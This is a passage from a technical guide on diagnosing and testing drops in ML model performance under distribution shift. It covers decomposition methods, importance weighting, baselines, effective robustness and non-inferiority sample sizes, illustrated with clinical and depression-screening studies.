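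The changed relation accounts for three quarters of the drop in Maryland. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. A tester investigating a real drop would know that something was missing but not which input it was.

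The model trained only on people aged 25 and under had a large unfamiliar-inputs term, and it did need new data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. For the model whose training data merely contained too many young people, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Unfamiliar inputs were still the largest term in that case, so following the advice to collect more data would have been an unnecessary expense. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the harder mix and unfamiliar inputs is somewhat arbitrary.

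#### When the ages do not overlap

For the model trained on young people, the changed-relation term of −0.01 reflects the relation between inputs and employment only among the young, because the shared distribution contains almost nobody over 25. The term therefore doesn't show that the relation is the same at all ages. If the relation were different among older people, the method would count the extra errors under unfamiliar inputs.

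When the age ranges do not overlap, as might happen with a corpus of students and a corpus of retired people, there is no shared distribution over age and the decomposition is invalid. The tester has to leave age out and compare people on other features, such as the length of the recording, the topics people talk about or the features that the model has learned. Cai and colleagues show that the formula works with any such set of features. But the changed-relation term then includes every effect of age that the chosen features do not capture, whether older people's words mean something different or their depression is milder and harder to detect.

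The features in the two corpora also need to overlap. If the membership model can tell which corpus almost every record came from, as it could with the tissue images from different hospitals, a few unusual people will receive nearly all the weight. The tester should check how many people that is before relying on the result.

The choice of features can reverse the diagnosis. Cai and colleagues studied two models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They split each model's drop in accuracy using the features that model had learned. For the model with ordinary training, the changed relation contributed nothing and the other terms contributed 7.4 points. The other model had been trained to learn features that looked the same in both periods. Its accuracy fell by almost as much, 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those came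 from the changed relation. The training had hidden the differences between the images without making the model more accurate on the later ones.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) points out that when someone tests a model on inputs outside its training data, ordinary extrapolation errors can look like concept shift. It avoids this problem by comparing the corpora without training a model of the outcome. Its method splits the information that a record's inputs and outcome give about which corpus it came from into two parts: the information from the inputs alone, and the information the outcome adds once the inputs are known. The second part measures concept shift. In its experiments, this measure separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly, but it doesn't show how much the shift reduces accuracy.

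DISDE can't split a drop in AUC either, because AUC is calculated from pairs of people rather than from each person's loss. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues) proposes a method for measures such as AUC that separates the effect of differences between samples from a model's failure to generalize. The method standardizes the result to a chosen target population, using each person's estimated probability of belonging to a given sample.

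### Which people and which variables

An average can conceal a large drop in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point drop may not matter, but it could come from a much larger drop among patients with one disease.

SHIFT first looks for a group of people for whom the model's performance has fallen. The tester decides beforehand how large the group must be and how large a fall matters. The method uses part of the data to find the people whose expected loss rises most, and the rest to test whether the rise in that group exceeds the tester's threshold. It does this separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. If it finds a group, it then tests whether a change in just one or a few variables could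 explain the fall.

Singh and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. They trained it at an academic hospital and tested it at a hospital that serves mostly poorer patients, where accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Changes in the inputs caused a fall of 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the variable that best explained the problem, both for the changes in the inputs and for the change in their relation to the outcome. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant fall in any group.

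So the drop, which looked like a harder population and a changed relation, came partly from a difference in record-keeping. Fixing the variable would have been a better remedy than any amount of retraining.

In another test, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a group containing half the people. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for that group and those variables raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.730. The intervals for the two updated AUCs overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

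SHIFT flags any variable it cannot rule out as an explanation, so a flagged variable is only a candidate. With little data, it can rule out few variables, and the list will be long. The hospital example was convincing because the researchers went on to check the records.

### Estimating the drop before there are labels

A clinic often has recordings of its patients long before it knows which of them are depressed. The tester can still estimate the model's error there with importance weighting, which weights people in the held-out source data so that as a group they resemble the clinic's patients. Each source person's weight is q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how common their inputs are in the target and p(x) is how common they are in the source. A membership model can estimate this ratio. The weighted average of the source errors is the predicted error in the target.

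*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) shows that this approach works for many common measures of performance, even when the model is wrong. The approach requires outcomes from the source population but only inputs from the target, and it assumes that people with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations.

In the example with long and short recordings, weighting the source errors to a corpus with 20% long and 80% short recordings gives a predicted error rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The actual rate was 31%. The extra 5 points come from the changed relation, and nothing in the unlabelled recordings could have revealed them. The same may have happened with real patients at the fifth hospital in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*.

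Testers can't check the assumption without target outcomes, but they can calculate how much it matters. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) let the outcome be more or less common in the target than in the source among people with the same inputs, and recalculate the model's performance for a range of such differences. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest version multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. If a model doesn't flag someone whose risk in the source population would be 20%, the chance of a mistake is 20%, but it rises to 33% if the odds in the target are twice as high. If the model flags someone with a 60% risk, doubling the odds lowers the chance of a mistake from 40% to 25%. The overall error could go up or down, depending on how many people the model flags. If the model remains good enough over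 every plausible difference in odds, the clinic has some reason to try it before collecting labels.

Importance weighting can also be worse than doing nothing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. They estimated its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are true positives, and compared the estimates with the true scores:

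| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assuming no change | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| More customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault recorded half the customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Weighting worked almost perfectly when customers really had become less active. When a data fault replaced half the customers' activity with zeros, weighting treated the affected customers like people who had stopped listening, who cancel more often. The inputs looked similar in both cases, so the tester has to know how the data were recorded to choose the right estimate. Speech data can go wrong in the same way. If a cheap microphone misses quiet words, talkative people will appear to say little, and weighting will compare them with people who really did say little.

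### When only some people have a recorded outcome

Source outcomes can be incomplete too. A hospital knows a patient's blood-test result only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. A tester who uses only patients with results is evaluating the model on an unusual group, even before anyone applies the model to a new population.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, June 2026) corrects for both problems at once. The simplest form of the correction takes each source person with a recorded outcome and divides their importance weight, q(x)/p(x), by the probability that someone with those inputs has a recorded outcome. If only one in four people with the same inputs was tested, the weight of each tested person is multiplied by four. The full method also trains a model to predict the loss from the inputs, averages its predictions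 over the target population, and uses the weighted source people to correct that average. This makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in either the weights or the predicted losses.

The method needs four assumptions:

- Among source people with the same inputs, those with a recorded outcome are no more or less likely to have the condition than those without one.
- The relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both populations.
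- Every kind of person in the source has some chance of having their outcome recorded.
- Every kind of person in the target also appears in the source, and none is vastly more common in the target.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, including one with older patients. They simulated the patients' outcomes so that they would know the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome. At all three hospitals, the method had less bias than methods that correct for only one of the problems, and less than a simpler combination of both corrections. But at the hospital with older patients, the results varied too much for the researchers to tell which method had the smallest total error.

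They also used real blood tests, such as one for heart damage. The methods sometimes gave conflicting estimates of how well the model would do at a new hospital, and nobody could check which was right because the untested patients had no results.

In further simulations, the researchers broke the assumptions one at a time. Every method became more biased as the relation between inputs and outcome in the target population moved further from the original. The same happened when something missing from the data affected both the outcome and whether anyone recorded it. Depression data could easily have this problem. If a doctor gives the questionnaire only to patients who look sad, and the model receives only what patients say, then patients who say the same things will have different chances of being depressed depending on whether they got the questionnaire.

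## What to compare a drop with: retrained models, simple baselines and other models

A model whose AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 has a large drop but may still be useful, while a model that guesses at random has no drop because its AUC is 0.5 in every population. The size of a drop also depends on the source result, which can be high because the source population was easy to rank or because some people were in both the training and test data. Source performance also doesn't show the best result any model could achieve in the target population.

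Testers can learn more about a drop by running other models on the target corpus. A model retrained on that corpus shows how much of the drop new training could recover. A simple baseline, such as a model that uses only age and sex, shows whether the original model adds anything. Testing many models on the same source and target corpora shows whether the drop is larger than usual.

### A model retrained on the target population

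The Barthel Index measures how independently a person can manage everyday activities such as eating, dressing and walking. The Computational Barthel Index Tool uses medical records to predict whether a nursing-home resident will need help with each of nine activities now and in 3, 6 and 12 months. Its developers trained it on 181,213 US veterans, who had a mean age of 72 and were 97% men. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) tested it unchanged on 843,836 residents of other US nursing homes, who had a mean age of 80 and were 60% women.

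The tool consists of 72 models. Half are for people with no previous assessment. These models receive age, sex, race, and the time since doctors first and last recorded each of 281 kinds of diagnosis. The other half also receive the person's most recent assessment.

The researchers then rebuilt the models from scratch with the same inputs, using 80% of the new patients for training and the other 20% for testing. These are the AUCs, averaged over the nine activities:

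| | Veterans | Unchanged, new patients | Rebuilt, new patients | Drop | Recoverable by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No earlier assessment** | | | | | |
| Now | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.741 | 0.102 | 0.048 |
| 3 months | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.166 | 0.105 |
| 6 months | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.692 | 0.151 | 0.097 |
| 12 months | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.682 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| **With an earlier assessment** | | | | | |
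| Now | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| 3 months | 0.876 | 0.738 | 0.960 | 0.138 | 0.222 |
| 6 months | 0.808 | 0.742 | 0.960 | 0.066 | 0.218 |
| 12 months | 0.772 | 0.735 | 0.960 | 0.037 | 0.225 |

For current status without an earlier assessment, the drop is 0.102. Retraining recovers 0.048 of it. The retrained model, which uses the same inputs, still scores 0.054 lower on these patients than the original did on veterans, so about half of the drop is not due to the old model's weights.

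The remaining 0.054 could come from missing information rather than from older or female patients being harder to predict. If the new records are less complete than the veterans' records, retraining can't restore what is missing. The rebuilt models also had about four times as many patients to learn from, so some of the "recoverable" 0.048 may come from having more data.

With an earlier assessment, the plain drop can be badly misleading. At 12 months, the unchanged model is 0.225 below the rebuilt model, which reaches 0.960, but only 0.037 below its own source result, so the drop alone might make it seem robust. At 3 months, the unchanged model is 0.222 below the rebuilt model and 0.138 below its source result.

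#### Whether the rebuilt models are believable

The rebuilt models had an AUC of 0.96 at every horizon, so they predicted dependency a year ahead as well as they predicted it on the same day. This is suspicious because people's health changes over a year. Among veterans, the AUC fell as expected, from 0.947 for current status to 0.772 a year ahead.

There may be an innocent explanation, since Ngana and colleagues included only people with at least three consecutive years of assessments, and such long-stay residents may change slowly. But the unchanged models also received the earlier assessment and reached only about 0.74. Alternatively, information about the outcome may have leaked into the inputs when the researchers assembled the data. Without an explanation, it is safer to treat 0.22 as an upper limit on what retraining could recover. The results for the rebuilt models without an earlier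 assessment are more believable, because their AUC falls with time in the usual way.

Some published figures also conflict. With an earlier assessment, the unchanged 3-month models were right 73.1% of the time at a threshold of 0.5. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.064. Every wrong classification at that threshold adds at least 0.5² = 0.25 before averaging, so a model that is wrong 26.9% of the time must have a Brier score of at least 0.067. The discrepancy is small, but either at least one of the figures is wrong or they describe different data.

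#### What caused the drop

The shortage of women in the training data does not seem to explain the drop, even though the developers trained the tool almost entirely on men. In the new population, the AUC for current status without an earlier assessment was 0.695 for men and 0.687 for women. If the shortage had caused the drop, the AUC for men should have stayed close to the original 0.795. The other horizons and the models with an earlier assessment show similarly small differences between the sexes.

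Age doesn't explain much of this drop either. The AUC was 0.658 for people aged 70 to 74, who were close to the veterans' average age, and 0.673 for people aged 80 and over. If old age were the main problem, the oldest group should have done worst. Neither figure is directly comparable with 0.795, which also counts pairs of people of different ages. Age seems to matter more when the model uses an earlier assessment. At 3 months, the AUC of those models fell steadily from 0.809 among people under 60 to 0.718 among those aged 80 and over. The youngest group is unusual, however, because people under 65 generally qualify for Medicare, the US public insurance programme that supplied the records, through disability.

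Differences in record-keeping are at least as plausible a cause. Ngana and colleagues had to reconstruct the tool's inputs from insurance claims, and they did not exclude people whose claims were probably incomplete. The tool counts an illness as absent if no diagnosis is recorded, so a missing claim can make a sick person look healthy. The assessment form had also changed in 2010, so the researchers had to translate the new answers into the old categories. Rebuilding a model can correct for consistent differences in coding, but not for missing diagnoses.

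#### Calibration and adaptation

Ngana and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of people with similar predictions. For the unchanged models without an earlier assessment, the error was 0.233 for current status and 0.363 at 12 months, compared with 0.033 and 0.128 with an earlier assessment. They describe the calibration curves as generally close to the ideal line, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 36 percentage points.

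These errors matter at the tool's threshold of 0.5. When they had no earlier assessment to use, the 12-month models found 70% of the veterans who would need help a year later but only 34% of such people in the new population.

Ngana and colleagues also tried adaptation, which adjusts the original model's parameters using data from the new population. For current status without an earlier assessment, the adapted models reached 0.743, almost the same as the rebuilt models' 0.741. The two methods were equally close at every other horizon, with or without an earlier assessment.

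The researchers tested how much local data adaptation needs by using between 0.01% (roughly 70 patients' worth) and 50% of the training set. The AUC improved even with fairly small subsets, and each increase in data helped less. They conclude that adaptation suits organisations with too little data to build their own model. That is plausible, but they compared adapted and rebuilt models only on the full training set, where neither had an advantage. To show that adaptation needs less data, they would have to rebuild models from the same small subsets. They also report only the AUC after adaptation, so we don't know whether adaptation fixed the calibration.

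With a smaller corpus, the main danger is that the retrained reference model is too weak. As with the refitted AUC, a model trained on a few dozen people may do worse than the unchanged one. That would show that there is too little data for retraining, and the unchanged model may still have lost performance.

### A simple baseline

A simple baseline needs much less data than a retrained model. *Screening for Depression and Anxiety Using a Nonverbal Working Memory Task* (Georgescu, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) uses one to test two models from thymia, a mental health assessment company. The player spends five minutes on a memory game, watching a series of numbered cards and tapping when one matches the previous card or, in a harder round, the card before that. The models receive the player's reaction times and errors, along with age, gender, type of device and how often the person has played.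 One model predicts whether the player scores 10 or more on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire, and the other does the same for an anxiety questionnaire.

The company had trained the models on more than 6,000 people, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, with a mean age of 35. The researchers tested them on 69 Brazilians aged 51 to 92, with a mean age of 71, who were receiving home care:

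| AUC | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the game, all sessions | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Model with the game, first session only | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Age and gender only | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Georgescu and colleagues give no AUC for held-out people from the original population, so nobody can calculate a drop. The baseline still makes the result informative. A model that simply gives higher scores to women or to younger people is no better than guessing in this group, so most of the depression model's ability must come from something other than sex and age.

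The full model's advantage over the baseline probably comes from the game results, although the comparison doesn't quite prove it. The full model also uses the type of device and the number of times a person has played, which the baseline doesn't. The number of plays could help the model if, for example, depressed people play less often. The result for first sessions makes this explanation unlikely, because everyone has played equally often at that point and the AUC was still 0.79. The type of device could still have contributed. A better baseline would have included every input except the game results.

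A baseline can also be weak because it has failed to transfer. A baseline trained mostly on younger adults may have learned a relation between age and depression that doesn't hold among people over 50. A second baseline, fitted to the target corpus, is worth adding if the tester has enough labelled people. The first baseline shows whether the original model transfers better than a simple one, and the second shows whether a clinic could do as well with information it already has.

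#### What 69 people can show

Only 15 of the 69 people had depression scores above the cut-off, and 19 had anxiety scores above theirs. The researchers give a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.87 for the depression model's AUC. This is good evidence that the model does better than guessing, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.47 is probably too large to be luck. But an AUC of 0.65 would be poor and 0.87 would be excellent, so we can't tell from this test whether the model lost much accuracy in the new population.

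The anxiety result is harder to interpret. The main analysis gives more weight to people who played many times, so a few frequent players whom the model misjudged could have lowered the AUC to 0.63. The first-session analysis avoids this problem but uses less data, and with 19 anxious people the difference between the two AUCs could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted an AUC of at least 0.7 for both models. The anxiety model reached that only in the first-session analysis, so reporting the 0.76 alone would be misleading.

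The researchers report the depression model's sensitivity (0.72) and specificity (0.69) near the equal-error point in the Brazilian data. At a threshold chosen for younger people, the model might flag far too many of these players, who were slower and made more errors than the people in the training data. The researchers all worked with thymia or with its customer, the home-care company that recruited the patients.

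#### Baselines that need no training

One useful baseline is a simple rule that predicts the more common outcome for everybody. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is right at least half the time. At 12 months, the unchanged Barthel models without an earlier assessment did worse than this rule. They were right only 48.8% of the time at their usual threshold, even though their AUC of 0.592 was slightly better than guessing.

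When a model's inputs include an earlier assessment, the natural baseline is to predict that nothing will change. A nursing home, for example, could rank residents by how much help they needed at their last assessment. If this ranking had an AUC of about 0.95 for predictions a year ahead, the rebuilt models' 0.96 would be believable but unimpressive, whereas if the ranking's AUC were 0.75, the 0.96 would look much more like a mistake.

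### Other models tested on the same two corpora

If one model loses 10 points of accuracy in a new population, it helps to know whether similar models lose 2 points or 20. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a way to make this comparison. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The first has a much smaller drop, but the second is slightly more accurate in the new setting.

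Their solution is to ask what target accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same source accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. To calculate it, the tester:

1. collects many models trained on the source corpus without any special technique for robustness;
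2. measures the accuracy of each on held-out source data and on the target corpus;
3. converts every accuracy to its log-odds and plots target against source with one point per model;
4. fits a straight line through the points and converts its predictions back to accuracies.

The conversion spreads out accuracies near 100%, where gaining one point is harder than it is near 50%. Suppose the line predicts a target accuracy of 65% for models with a source accuracy of 80%, and 79% for those with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +10 points, and the second has −3 points.

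A clinic choosing between those two models on accuracy alone would still pick the second, because 76% is more than 75%. Effective robustness is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training method protects a model against the shift. If the model is on the line, its target accuracy is what its source accuracy predicts, and the method has given no extra protection.

#### How well the line fits

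Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers on an original test set and on new photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble it. They used the 78 ordinary models to fit a line predicting accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the original set, and the fit was almost perfect. Most techniques meant to make models more robust did not raise them above this line. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and the best of these were only about 1 to 2 percentage points above it.

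*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models and to other shifts, such as satellite images from later years. The fit was very close in most cases. Models trained for less time or on less data were less accurate on both datasets but stayed on the same line. This could help a tester who has only one model to compare with others, because training the same kind of model on random fractions of the source corpus adds points to the plot with little compute.

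There is some evidence of a similar pattern outside images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) tested 19 types of model on 15 tasks with tabular data and found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. But that figure pools all the tasks. Some tasks are easy in both populations and others are hard in both, which would produce a correlation even if the models that did better on each task in the source population had no advantage in the target population.

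### When the best source model is not the best target model

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy can fail badly when the target is a new hospital. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source data, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Without a line to compare models against, effective robustness has little meaning, and source accuracy is almost useless for choosing a model.

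#### Source scores too close to the maximum

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found a similar problem with white blood cells. They took 15 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features to recognise five types of cell. They then tested the classifiers on images from other laboratories with different equipment. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the five types of cell, and the target is the dataset on which the encoders' ranking changed most:

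| Encoder | Source | Target | Target rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.552 | 10 |
| Lunit-DINO | 0.995 | 0.609 | 5 |
| Phikon | 0.995 | 0.410 | 14 |
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.704 | 1 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.991 | 0.650 | 3 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997 on the source, while their target scores ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. A line fitted to such data would be little use for predicting a new model's target score. The encoder with the best source score came tenth on the target. It did somewhat better with larger images, the size its developers had intended, but still scored below RedDino. When the researchers used each of four datasets in turn as the source, the encoder that scored best on the source was not the best on the target in 8 of the 12 source-target pairs.

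DinoBloom's developers had trained their encoders on all three target datasets, and Sharma and Tapadiva could not separate the effect of this exposure from that of different scanners. A model can appear robust if its encoder was trained on the target data, so anyone comparing models built on public encoders should check what data those encoders were trained on.

#### A good line that hides a bad group

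A strong overall correlation can also conceal a group of people for whom the better source models do worse. Here is an invented example, in which group A makes up 75% of the target corpus:

| Accuracy | Source | Target, group A | Target, group B | Target, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 75% | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model | 85% | 68% | 85% | 72.3% |

The stronger model does better overall in the target population, as the line would predict, because it gains so much in group B. But the weaker model would be the better choice for three quarters of the people.

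In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in real data. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, and it found 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

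With so many images to choose from, a search like this might find a negative correlation by luck, so the researchers chose the images using some of the models and calculated the correlation across others. It stayed negative, even when the two sets of models had different architectures. The correlation remained strongly positive on images picked at random and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images were not simply the hardest ones.

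The selected patients differed from the rest in sex and race, so the finding is relevant to demographic shifts. The researchers attribute the reversal to shortcuts, features that help predict the outcome in the source but not reliably elsewhere. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS article about the study, gives the example of a model that may learn to diagnose pneumonia only in old people if most of the pneumonia patients in its training data are old.

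The article also says the best model at one hospital may be the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. A correlation of −0.60 supports a weaker claim, that models with higher source accuracy tended to do worse on those images. The best model need not have come last, and accuracy need not have been low. Running the algorithm requires knowing which images the models got right, so a hospital could not use it to identify the affected patients before collecting any labels.

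The same reversal appeared in about 25% of tumour images from one new hospital and 40% from another. In a collection of sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images. A good overall linear fit can therefore hide a reversal in a much larger share of images in some datasets than in others.

#### Noisy labels

Errors in the training labels can reverse the line even without a hidden group. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits whose colour was partly related to the label, and deliberately mislabelled some of them. In the test images, the labels were correct and colour was a less reliable clue. Networks that did better on the source also did better on the target when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on the target when many were. In another experiment, on satellite images, stopping the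 training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern.

Depression questionnaires also produce some wrong labels, so the same thing could happen to a depression model that fits its training data too closely. But the digits are an artificial case, and the effect may not be as large with speech.

#### A straight line as a warning

A close fit may even be a sign that the test was too easy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test of whether models depend on harmful shortcuts should not produce a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy. If it does, the shortcuts probably still work in the target data. By this argument, many standard robustness benchmarks cannot show whether a model has learned to avoid shortcuts.

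Suppose a pneumonia model relies on age, and most of the pneumonia patients at the second hospital are also old. Models that use this shortcut will do well at both hospitals, and the points will fall on a line. The shortcut will fail only for young patients with pneumonia and old patients without it. A tester with enough labelled patients should draw the plot separately for each age band and sex, and check whether the models that do best overall also do best in each group.

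## When a small drop is evidence of robustness

A small drop is evidence that a model is robust only to the extent that a fragile model would probably have shown a larger drop in the same test. This is an application of the severity requirement in Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), under which data are evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. A drop of 0.03 can therefore be strong evidence of robustness or almost none, depending on the standard error and how the tester chose the people.

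### How much a drop of 0.03 counts

Suppose a tester measures a drop of 0.03 and wants to know whether the model is robust, with a true drop of 0, or fragile, with a true drop of 0.10. If measured drops are normally distributed around the true drop with standard error s, the likelihood ratio is

exp[((0.03 − 0.10)² − (0.03 − 0)²) / 2s²] = exp(0.002 / s²)

This ratio is how many times more probable the result would be with no drop than with a drop of 0.10. It is about 3.5 if the standard error s is 0.04, and about 7,000 if s is 0.015. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives the statistician Richard Royall's benchmarks of 8 for moderately strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence, so a ratio of 3.5 is weak evidence.

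The ratio compares only the two values the tester chooses. Even with the smaller standard error, the same result favours a true drop of 0.05 over no drop by about 3 to 1, which the figure of 7,000 does not show. Mayo discusses a similar problem with swans. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over the refuted claim by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests the 90% claim.

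Mayo's alternative is to calculate how probably the test would have given a worse result if the claim were false. For the claim that the true drop is below some limit, this is the probability of measuring a drop above 0.03 if the true drop equals the limit:

| Claim | Standard error 0.04 | Standard error 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| True drop is below 0.03 | 50% | 50% |
| True drop is below 0.05 | 69% | 91% |
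| True drop is below 0.10 | 96% | over 99.9% |

With the larger standard error, the test would very probably have detected a drop of 0.10, but the likelihood ratio is only 3.5, partly because the observed drop of 0.03 doesn't fit "no drop" perfectly either. Under both approaches, the smaller standard error makes the evidence much stronger.

### The non-inferiority test

Drug researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. To apply the same method to portability, the tester fixes a margin, the largest acceptable drop, before seeing any results. The null hypothesis is that the true drop is at least as large as the margin. The tester rejects it, and concludes that the drop is acceptable, only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below the margin.

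This is different from finding "no significant difference". Here are two invented tests with a margin of 0.05:

| Measured drop | Standard error | 95% interval | Significantly above zero | Whole interval below the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.050 | −0.08 to 0.12 | No | No |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.004 to 0.036 | Yes | Yes |

The first test finds no significant drop because it is too small to detect one, while the second detects a real drop and shows that it is acceptable. People often confuse the two. Halsey reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as showing no effect.

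The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which gives a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin. A tester who can tolerate a 5% chance can use a 90% interval.

The agency also warns that a careless trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. When researchers are looking for a difference, this tends to hide the effect they hope to find, but in a non-inferiority trial it can produce the result they want. Noisy labels can similarly make a drop in performance look smaller in portability tests. Suppose a model's true AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80. In both corpora, one in five people labelled depressed is not, one in five people labelled healthy is depressed, and these errors are unrelated to the model's scores. The measured AUCs will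 be about 0.74 and 0.68, a drop of 0.06 instead of 0.10.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) estimates how likely a classifier is to be right on each record, then applies a non-inferiority test to those estimates. The result is reliable only if the estimates are as accurate for the new users as for the original test data, which is doubtful when the population has changed.

### How many people the test needs

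Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.010 on held-out source data, and about 30% of the target population has the condition. The tester wants to rule out a drop of 0.05 at a one-sided error rate of 5%, with an 80% chance of doing so if there is no true drop.

1. The standard error of the drop must be at most 0.05 / (1.645 + 0.842) = 0.0201. The first number in the brackets comes from the 5% error and the second from the 80% chance of success.
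2. Part of this comes from the source test. The target AUC's standard error can be at most √(0.0201² − 0.010²) = 0.0174.
3. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, this takes about 900 independent people, about 270 of them with the condition.

If each person provided three recordings and the intraclass correlation was 0.6, the tester would need about 660 people and 2,000 recordings.

The number of people depends heavily on the margin and on the assumption that the model has lost nothing:

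| Margin | True drop | People needed in the target corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 6,500 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 6,000 |

A tester who expects a small loss should account for it when choosing the sample size, because a model with a true drop of 0.02 is within the acceptable margin of 0.05 but will often fail a test of 900 people.

The source test must also be large enough. A source standard error of 0.010 requires about 2,750 people at the same prevalence. If that standard error were above about 0.020, no target corpus would be large enough, because the source test alone would account for all the permitted uncertainty.

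Comparing two models takes a smaller sample when both are tested on the same people. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that, for continuous scores, a correlation of 0.8 between two tests' results reduces the number of people needed by 68% compared with a correlation of 0.3. A portability test can't reduce its sample size this way because its two AUCs come from different people.

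### Justifying the margin

The margin should be based on the decisions the model supports. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 10% of whom have depression, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75. The model flags 300 people, and the clinic has enough staff to interview 320. If sensitivity and specificity both fell to 0.725, the model would flag 320 people, so the clinic can tolerate a drop of 2.5 percentage points in each. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in people with and without depression, this corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.83 to 0.80, which gives a margin of 0.03.

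With the other assumptions of the plan above, that margin requires about 6,000 people. A tester who has only 200 might choose a margin of 0.10 instead, but the European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a margin to fit the sample size in drug trials. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important loss, researchers should acknowledge that rather than pick an arbitrary margin they can achieve.

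The agency also does not accept a margin just because most of the benefit would remain. With a margin of 0.10, a model with an AUC of 0.80 could fall to 0.70 and keep two thirds of its advantage over guessing. But if a simple baseline reaches 0.72 in the target population, the margin would allow a model that is worse than the baseline.

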